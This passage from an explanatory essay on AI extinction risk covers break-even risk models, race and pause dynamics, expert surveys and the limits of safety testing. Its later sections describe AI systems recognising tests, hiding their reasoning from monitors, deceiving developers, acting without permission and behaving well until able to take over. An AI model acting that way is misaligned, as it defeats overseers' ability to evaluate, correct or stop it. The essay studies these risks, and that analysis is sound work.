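Counting future generations does not automatically lower the limit. In Jones's simple model, population size and the discount rate cancel out because extinction would destroy the same future that a successful AI would enrich. Multiplying both U₀ and U₁ by a million leaves their ratio unchanged.

The limit falls sharply when the benefit goes mostly to people now alive. Kent's long future, with ten billion people at a time for a billion years, contains about a billion years of life for every person living today. Adding those years to both sides of Bostrom's comparison gives

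1 − (40 + 1,000,000,000)/(1,400 + 1,000,000,000),

which is about 1.4 in a million. On this view, the 1,360 years that each living person stands to gain are real but tiny compared with what extinction would destroy.

The limit rises again if the AI would also improve the distant future. If all those later lives became 10% better, the limit would return to about 9%. The limit also rises if the AI would protect humanity from other causes of extinction. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of going extinct from other causes, and a safe AI would eliminate that risk. Building the AI then increases the overall chance of survival only if its own risk is below 5%.

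Growiec and Prettner doubt that this protection is worth much compared with the danger from AI. Humanity would probably survive natural hazards alone for at least a few hundred thousand years, and Growiec and Prettner think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred. They expect an AI without guaranteed alignment to cut humanity's expected future to decades. They add that AI could increase the other risks, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

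### Building now or building later

So far the alternative has been never to build the AI. If waiting would make it safer, a risk below break-even is no longer enough to justify building it today. Suppose the risk is *p* now and would be *q* after a delay, and the delay destroys a fraction *d* of the value of success. Waiting is better if

(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

U₀ doesn't affect the choice between launching now and waiting, since both options end with building the AI. If the AI would make life twice as good, a 20% risk is well below the 50% limit. But if two years of work would reduce the risk to 10%, and the delay would lose 2% of the benefit, launching now is a mistake, because it has an 80% chance of success while waiting is equivalent to an 88% chance.

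Bostrom models this choice by assuming that safety research gradually lowers the risk of a failed launch while people continue to die from other causes. When the risk starts low, the best policy in his model is to launch immediately, or after a couple of months if safety research is exceptionally fast. When it starts higher, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is longest when research moves at an intermediate pace, because very fast research is soon finished and waiting achieves little when research is very slow. If the initial risk is extremely high and research does not reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

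These results depend on how many people die during the delay. If people have 40 years left on average and face a constant yearly risk of death, that risk is 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most deaths come in old age and most people are not yet old. This difference can reverse the decision. Suppose five years of research would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. At 2.5% a year, nearly 12% of people would die before the launch, and building now would be slightly better. At 0.8%, only about 4% would die, and waiting would be clearly better.

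Someone who gives future generations equal weight would wait much longer. The deaths of people now alive are a small part of the total value at stake, so *d* is close to zero and almost any reduction in risk is worth years of delay. Bostrom notes that in 2003 he himself concluded that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of existential catastrophe. His newer analysis differs because it counts only people now alive.

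His practical advice is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can work on the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which extends Jones's framework, Houlden also found that pausing is best in some cases. Houlden reached this result after correcting a coding error in August 2025.

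Safety research can backfire when the person deciding is less cautious than the rest of humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Suppose a company's director would launch at a 30% risk but not at 60%. If a new technique cuts the risk from 60% to 30%, she launches, and the risk humanity actually faces rises from zero to 30%.

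### The argument that rivals will build it anyway

If a company's rivals would build the AI anyway, with a 30% risk of extinction and the same benefits, holding back is worth 0.7U₁, and going first is better at any risk below 30%. The value of life without AI no longer affects the calculation, because AI gets built either way. One reader of *On extinction risk over time and AI* remarks that many arguments go no further than this because they assume developers could never coordinate a halt.

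This argument depends on a system's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a baseline, and developers choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have compared their systems with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. European transport regulators use a similar rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. That rule works in transport because the standard becomes stricter as technology improves, but the standard may loosen when AI developers compare themselves with one another.

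Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each developer may release a model that is up to 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already available. If the first model has a 0.1% risk of causing extinction, the fiftieth after it could have a risk of nearly 12%, even though every release followed this rule.

The argument about rivals also justifies too much risk when everyone uses it. Imagine three companies, each planning a system with a 20% risk of extinction. Each would prefer that all three stopped, but each expects the other two to continue, so all three continue and their predictions come true. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, while humanity faces a 20% risk that nobody has chosen to accept.

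A developer can reply that regretting this situation does not change it. Stopping alone may achieve nothing if a company cannot influence its rivals, but few leading companies are in that position. If one stopped, the others might have more time for safety work, which might lower their risk from 20% to 15%. The company's participation would then add five percentage points. It can also offer to stop if the others do. An honest report would therefore give the risk the company adds compared with what rivals are expected to do, which is five points in this example, and compared with a joint halt, which is still 20 points.

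### When two rival states would both stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a halt could serve the interests of two competing states. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival may be worth as little as 0. In a catastrophe, both states suffer a loss of *C*.

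The best choice depends on how large *C* is. With two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything, and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with a win worth 1 | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races |

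These costs are easier to judge on the scale used earlier, with extinction at 0 and winning at 1. A cost of 1.6 means life under a victorious rival is about 61% as good as winning, and a cost of 8.9 means it is about 90% as good. So a government that thinks defeat would be bad but clearly survivable should want a mutual pause, while one that considers defeat nearly as bad as extinction should race.

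Making victory less valuable or the technology more uncertain lowers both thresholds and makes a pause easier to sustain. A state with a large lead can pause and still probably win, but the other state may see racing as its only chance. If it does, a moratorium fails because of the weaker state, even though the stronger one wants it.

The model may make pausing look better than it is. In the model, a state that pauses and wins always builds a safe AI, so no pause ends with alignment still unsolved. The model also leaves out policies between racing and pausing, and it treats the competition as a single decision by two governments. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these last two simplifications and expect that more countries would make a moratorium harder. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.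 Still, it shows that racing does not necessarily serve a state's interests, because that depends on how the state ranks defeat against extinction.

### Can benefits justify a risk that people never accepted?

The break-even formula adds everyone's gains and losses together. Many people object that a benefit to some cannot justify exposing everyone else to a risk of extinction without their consent.

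An average can also hide people who would be worse off. Suppose the AI has a 30% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each life. For an average person with 40 years left, the break-even risk is 33%, so the gamble seems worthwhile. The break-even risk is 67% for an 80-year-old with ten years left, but only 22% for a child with 70 years left. Launching the AI would therefore raise the 80-year-old's life expectancy and lower the child's.

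The best reply is that the gamble might benefit everyone. If a successful AI gave everyone 1,400 years, the break-even risk would be 95% for the child and 99% for the 80-year-old. At a 30% risk, both would gain hundreds of years of life expectancy. Refusing to build the AI also imposes a risk on people without their consent, because some will die of diseases it could have cured. Giving everyone a veto would therefore forbid waiting as well as building.

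This reply is strong against the idea that doing nothing is automatically fair, but weaker as a defence of launching. A surgeon may presume consent when a patient is unconscious and will soon die, but not when the patient can answer. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. People may also care about more than their own life expectancy. A grandmother who would gain from the gamble might still refuse it because she wants her grandchildren to grow up.

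The possibility of waiting weakens the reply further. Someone who refuses a 30% risk today might accept 1% in ten years, so asking her to choose between launching now and never launching misrepresents her options. The people most likely to decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. In their model, lowering the coefficient of risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%.

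## Estimating the risk by forecasting and by breaking it into steps

An estimate of extinction risk has to be made before the event, because nobody would be left afterwards to correct it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction.

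Surviving until some date is also a weak test of a forecast. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction over ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and both spread the risk evenly. The first implies a 95% chance of surviving the first five years, and the second implies 99.5%. If humanity survives those five years, someone who initially trusted the two equally should be only about 51% confident in the second forecaster.

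Forecasters have estimated the risk by asking experts for a probability, multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, and looking for past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI.

### Asking AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Random groups received different questions and wordings. One group of 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for this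 group. For another wording, which covered only the next 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the version of the question without a deadline, the median answer had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%.

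The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. Five answers of 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55% would match the survey almost exactly, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18.4%. The median would therefore meet a 15% limit, but the mean would exceed it.

The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answered 10%, and who shared Greenblatt's view that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, might put the risk of extinction alone at 2.5%.

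Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to critics in general that people underrate the survey's method because of misconceptions. The group's results on a different subject show how much framing can matter. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are not. In the next survey, the dates were still 56 years apart.

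The extinction answers look more robust than that. The two means from 2023 differ by less than two percentage points, and in the later survey the mean across all three wordings was 18.2%, almost the same as for the single wording. The sample is a bigger concern, because only one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from.

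### Asking other people

Estimates vary much more between groups than between wordings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people attending an event at Harvard answered nearly the same question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event may already be worried. The organisers also changed the wording slightly and asked the question two years later, after AI had improved a great deal.

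Estimates also vary with professional background. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared the predictions of subject experts with those of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that forecasters in an FRI tournament estimated the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives 0.38%, from a study that included 89 superforecasters. Both figures appear to come from the same tournament, the higher from the experts and the lower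 from the superforecasters.

If so, the two groups' answers to the same question differ by a factor of eight. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Their records are a reason to listen to them, but those records come from forecasting events that happen often enough to be scored. The experts know more about AI, but they may have entered the field because they were already worried about it.

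Even close agreement between estimates can be weak evidence if they share a source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' figure matches the latest median from AI researchers, but this doesn't confirm the researchers' estimate, because the models were probably trained on published expert surveys.

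### Comparing personal estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quotes him correctly but uses "this decade" in its summary, and The Irish Times gave the deadline as 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk through the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

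*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates from other researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Person | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
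|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | All humans die | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Extinction | Not reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not reported | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not reported | 25% |

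Amodei's figure is higher than Hubinger's, but he may not be more worried about extinction, because his figure covers a much broader event. Williams could give 70% and still expect humanity to survive if he thinks governments will probably act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a longer list, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It includes Christiano's 46%, which is his estimate of the chance that humanity ruins its future, not that it goes extinct.

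These lists are also poor samples. Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

Headlines about AI catastrophe can make a much milder event sound like extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, so a regulator could not compare these results with a limit on extinction risk.

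### Four ways to survive

A forecaster who gives only a number does not reveal which part of the problem she finds most worrying. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the problem into four "survival stories" and ask how likely each one is to fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
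- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

Each story faces a different difficulty. Rapid progress and heavy investment make a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who all want the benefits of AI. Powerful AI systems may come into conflict with people over scarce resources, or because people try to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

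Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of that outcome is the product of the four probabilities of failure. This is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if each story has a 90% chance of failing, and 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if each has a 50% chance.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident that humanity will survive. Whether they are right depends on how low the risk has to be. For a 1% risk, each story needs only a 68% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, which an optimist could defend. For a risk of one in a million, each would need about 97%, and few people could justify that much confidence in a worldwide ban.

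The total also understates the risk a regulator faces when a developer asks to launch a superintelligence, because both kinds of plateau have failed by then. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, the overall risk is 6%, but the risk once extremely powerful AI exists is 0.5², or 25%. The regulator needs to compare the 25% with her limit, since the 6% allows for the chance that nobody builds the system.

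The event and the period must also be converted to match the target's. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, and their "doom" includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy. A scientific barrier that held for only fifty years would protect humanity for the full period of a fifty-year target but would count as a failure on their time scale.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

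Each probability in the product has to be conditional, which means that the forecaster estimates it on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island that two shipping companies might visit. The stranded person needs to estimate how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't. If a storm kept the first boat in port, it probably kept the second there too, so someone who ignored the storm would overestimate the chance of rescue.

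Suppose alignment is either hard or easy in a way that affects everything else, and each possibility is equally likely. In the hard world every story has a 90% chance of failing, and in the easy world each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two worlds, every story has a 50% chance of failing, so someone who treated them as independent would calculate 6%. The correct figure is

½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴,

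which is about 33%. The first story still has a 50% chance of failing. But its failure suggests that we live in the hard world, so the second then has an 82% chance of failing, and the third and fourth have about 89% and 90%.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the difficulties facing the four stories are structurally independent, but different difficulties can have a common cause. Competition between companies makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time for alignment research. An AI that could deceive the people testing its goals could probably also deceive the people overseeing it.

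Sometimes one failure makes the next less likely. For example, governments might fail to agree on a ban because AI systems had caused no serious accidents, and that clean record would be some evidence that alignment was going well. A forecaster who only adjusted the risk upwards for linked failures would miss this.

### Different answers from the same steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of steps, starting from the conditions for disaster instead of the routes to survival. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he considered questions such as how likely AI systems are to be agentic, meaning that they plan and act to achieve goals. His final estimate was above 10%, but reviewers who used the same model reached different figures.

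Small disagreements about each step become large when people multiply the probabilities. If one reviewer gives 60% to each of six steps and another gives 80%, their totals are about 5% and 26%. The number of steps also affects the result. Someone who divides a disaster into ten steps and isn't comfortable giving any of them more than 90% will get a total of at most 35%.

A forecaster who starts from disaster will underestimate the risk if she overlooks a route to it, while one who starts from survival will overestimate the risk if she overlooks a way to survive. For example, adding a fifth survival story with a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed would halve the estimate of doom.

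The probability of each step is uncertain, often by several factors of ten. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that a single low value is then enough to make the product low, so most combinations of plausible values give a small risk, and "means are misleading". His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

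However, the mean is the right figure for deciding whether to launch. In the example of hard and easy worlds, the risk is 66% in one and 0.01% in the other. A developer who does not know which world she is in faces a 33% chance of killing everyone, no matter how harmless the easy world is. Bates's way of presenting the risk is more useful for research, because it shows how much we could gain by finding out which world we are in.

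In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers assesses the risk by following the arguments instead of multiplying probabilities. He describes layers of debate in which the first objections that come to mind have standard replies, which have replies of their own. In early 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks he was relying on first-layer arguments like this one until recently.

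Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he calculates that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or 30%. Someone can therefore decide that safety research is worthwhile without knowing how large the risk is, but they would need an estimate of the risk to decide whether a system meets a limit.

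### Comparing AI with past events

Another way to estimate the risk is to choose a reference class, a set of similar cases, and count how often the outcome occurred. A reader of *ai might kill everyone* uses mammal species as the reference class. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about one in 100,000 per decade. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10,000 times higher.

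But no other mammal has built machines that might outthink it, so the record of mammal species includes no cases of this danger. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier inventions will also get a low figure, because no invention has yet caused human extinction, but one who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will probably get a much higher figure. Using reference classes, Freitas-Groff gives a range for AI of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

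The two ends of that range differ by a factor of nearly 1,700, and later evidence does not remove the difference. If a developer's test results justify dividing the odds of extinction by 100, a regulator who started at 1 in 10,000 would put the risk at about 1 in a million, while one who started at 1 in 6 would put it at about 1 in 500. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the first would approve the system and the second would reject it. Reference classes are a useful check on a forecaster who has considered only the details of AI, but she still has to judge which past cases resemble it.

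### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), and republished the essay there in October 2026, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

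Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people trust probabilities because most published ones come from some grounded method. Estimates of extinction from AI do not come from any validated model, so putting them in numbers makes a guess look like a measurement. If somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would ask for the evidence. A government also has to justify its policies to the public, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

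Their criticism applies only to some forecasting. Narayanan advises the FRI's expert panel on AI and considers its work extremely valuable. Véliz's criticism is broader. She says predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless", and that we therefore learn little about the world from them.

One reply is that a government acts on an implicit number even if it refuses to use one. Suppose officials think a safe superintelligence would make life twice as good, so that the break-even risk is 50%. If they allow a launch because they expect it to do more good than harm, they are treating the risk as below 50%. Stating the figure at least lets other people challenge it.

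This reply correctly shows that officials need some view about whether the risk is above or below the limit, but it doesn't show that a survey median of 10% is a sound basis for that view. Officials may also have reasons that don't imply a probability, such as a belief that nobody may impose this kind of risk without consent.

The principle about freedom can also apply to AI companies. A company that launches a superintelligence exposes everyone to danger because of its own controversial belief that the system is safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

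How precisely a government needs to estimate the risk depends on the limit it sets. A reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests setting the thresholds first and then finding a plausible range for the risk, which may settle the matter without a precise estimate. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% falls within Aaronson's 2% limit, but the experts' 3% exceeds it. Both are far above Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. Someone who considers both estimates worthless will not accept them as proof of danger, but a developer could not use them as proof of safety either.

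Officials can also misread a low forecast of the risk. A reader of Hanania's essay points out that some forecasters may give low figures because they expect governments to ban or restrict AI. If officials concluded from such a forecast that no regulation was necessary, they would remove the reason it was low. A forecaster can avoid this by giving two figures, one assuming regulation and one assuming none.

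### What a forecasting record can check

Although nobody can score a forecast of extinction, people can score the same forecaster's predictions about related events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the FRI questions the same panel repeatedly, so researchers can track how individuals' views change as AI develops.

Tetlock is also involved in a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that the forecast chance of AI killing around a billion people is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Within a few years, people will be able to check the forecasts for the smaller disasters by seeing whether AI has caused several of them or none.

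Counting smaller AI disasters helps to estimate the risk of extinction if AI accidents resemble earthquakes, with many small ones for each large one. But Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to behave well until it can defeat humanity. In that case, the years before an extinction could look uneventful, and a forecaster with a perfect record on small disasters could be completely wrong about extinction.

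AI researchers seem to have badly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they expected it to take 22 years before AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years before it could solve long-standing problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that people already used AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This is a good reason to distrust the researchers' predicted dates, and faster progress would leave less time for safety work. But their estimates of how likely powerful AI is to kill us could still be right even if they are wrong about when it will arrive.

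## What tests, track records and safety cases can show

Forecasters disagree about the risk by large factors, and nobody can score their forecasts of extinction. A regulator might hope to learn more by testing the AI system. Engineers have tested dangerous machines for decades and know fairly precisely how much a test without failures can show.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose engineers run a system *n* times under the conditions in which people will use it, and it never fails. If each run has an independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on *p*.

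| Limit on the risk of failure per run | Runs without failure needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |
| One in 100 million | About 300 million |

Five test runs without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is below the 50% that Yudkowsky and Soares set as their minimal goal, while Russell's limit of one in 100 million would take hundreds of millions of such runs. If the system fails once during testing, engineers need about 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million to show that the rate is below one in a million.

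A clean record is also less reassuring about the future than it looks. Someone who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees a million clean runs should expect only about a 50% chance that the next million will all be clean.

This is a serious problem when an AI will handle more requests in use than it did in testing. Suppose an AI will answer a billion requests, any of which could in principle set off a catastrophe. To show that the chance of any catastrophe is below 1%, testers would need to run about 300 billion requests without one, which is 300 times as many as the AI will ever answer in use.

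Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability required of life-critical software. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in a billion hours, like the one for aircraft, takes about three billion hours without failure, or 340,000 years on a single machine. They also examined reliability growth models, which project forward the decline in the failure rate as engineers fix faults, and found that these still required far too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side did not help either, because the calculation then depends on the programs failing independently.

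In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini found that combining testing with other evidence, such as a model of the system's structure or a record of good engineering practice, supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but not one strong enough to establish ultra-high dependability. At the time, they saw no solution for systems that depend on complex software.

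Both papers are about what engineers can demonstrate. Careful design may make a system extremely reliable even if engineers can't prove that it is. But a regulator who, like Yudkowsky, requires justified belief before launch cannot count reliability that hasn't been demonstrated.

### Why AI tests are harder to interpret

AI developers can run many copies of a system at once, which gives them an advantage over aircraft makers. A million copies would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. The difficulty is that this approach relies on the test conditions matching those of real use.

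Tests for extinction risk cannot fully match real conditions. Testers can check whether an AI writes safe code or refuses to help with a weapon, but they cannot give it a real opportunity to kill everyone to see what it does. They have to use a simulation or a smaller temptation and assume that the AI would behave the same way if the opportunity were real. If they ran the five trials needed to set a 50% upper limit on the risk under fully realistic conditions, and the true risk was 50%, humanity would have about a 3% chance of surviving the tests.

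Years of harmless operation are evidence of safety only if the system stays the same, people keep using it for similar tasks, and somebody would have noticed any failures. A developer that replaces its model every few months starts a new record each time. The old record still helps if the new model resembles the old one, but testers have to judge how similar the models are.

AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which limits what testing can show, however many tests people run. Suppose a regulator thinks a system has a 10% chance of being lethal. A safe system always passes. A lethal one has a 10% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout; otherwise, it eventually fails one. Passing every test divides the odds that the system is lethal by at most ten, so the regulator's estimate can fall from 10% to about 1.1%. More tests of the same kind can't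 lower it further, because a lethal system that recognises every test would pass those too.

To get below 1.1%, the regulator needs tests that the AI can't recognise, or other evidence, such as readings of its aims from inside the neural network. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its real reasons, and the people monitoring it would lose a source of evidence.

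These precautions make testers more likely to notice a model gaming a test. They help less when the model recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a safe answer a million times and a dangerous one the next time. Testers can often estimate the probability of the dangerous answer from the model's word probabilities, even if the answer never appears in testing. They can then track how the highest probability they find increases as they try more prompts.

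For example, suppose that in a sample of 100 prompts, the prompt most likely to produce a dangerous answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. In a sample of 1,000, the highest chance is one in 10 million, and in a sample of 10,000, it is one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest probability a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, a million prompts will include one with about a 10% chance of producing the dangerous answer. A tester who only counted failures would probably have seen none in 10,000 prompts and had no warning.

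This method gets much more information from each test than counting failures, but it relies on the assumption that the pattern continues beyond the sample. It works only for behaviour that testers already know to look for and can recognise in a single answer, so it could miss an AI taking over through thousands of steps that each look harmless.

The assumption is weakest for an AI that behaves well because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves. The probability of an attack might stay close to zero in every sample, with no trend to warn of a change, and then jump when the AI sees an opportunity that would work.

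### The first critical try

Yudkowsky considers this jump the main reason alignment is so dangerous. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. One of his examples is an AI that can break into computers across the internet and use them to build something smarter than itself. People can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if an error on that first try kills everyone, no one will be left to correct it.

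He thinks that if people could go back four years and try again whenever an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Science normally relies on this kind of repetition, and he says that practically all the real lethality comes from not having it. Even with unlimited time but only one try, or unlimited tries but a deadline, he would consider the challenge terrifying by historical standards. He expects people to have only one try and a deadline.

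Developers cannot safely train an AI on dangerous tasks and correct its mistakes, because the first mistake could be fatal. They have to train a weaker or more restricted system and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Yudkowsky expects a more intelligent AI to have new options and new ways of thinking, so a problem might appear for the first time, or return after an earlier correction had suppressed it.

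Yudkowsky gives deception as an example. Suppose an AI starts to deceive its makers at some point as it becomes more intelligent. If we know nothing else about the order in which problems appear, he suggests treating deception as typical, with about half of the other problems appearing after it. Researchers would then face those later problems while the AI was already manipulating the evidence. The figure of one half is only a guess, and he presents it as one.

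The usual reply is that failures in weaker systems teach researchers a great deal about stronger ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some support. During limited internal use of a model designed to work for long periods, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

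In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The following month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

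These cases show that at least some serious alignment problems appear in systems too weak to kill everyone, and that tests can catch such problems but also miss some. In the first case, the company learned about the failures only because it was already using the model, and it could act on them because people could still switch the model off. Yudkowsky's argument is about a failure after which nobody could switch the AI off.

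Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately provoke future problems in weaker systems and learn to solve them there. For this to work, they would have to foresee every lethal problem, reproduce it early, and find a solution that still works on the powerful system. If they had a 95% chance of handling each problem, independently of the others, their chance of handling all of them would be about 36% with twenty problems and about 86% with three. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on the number of separate problems, which nobody knows.

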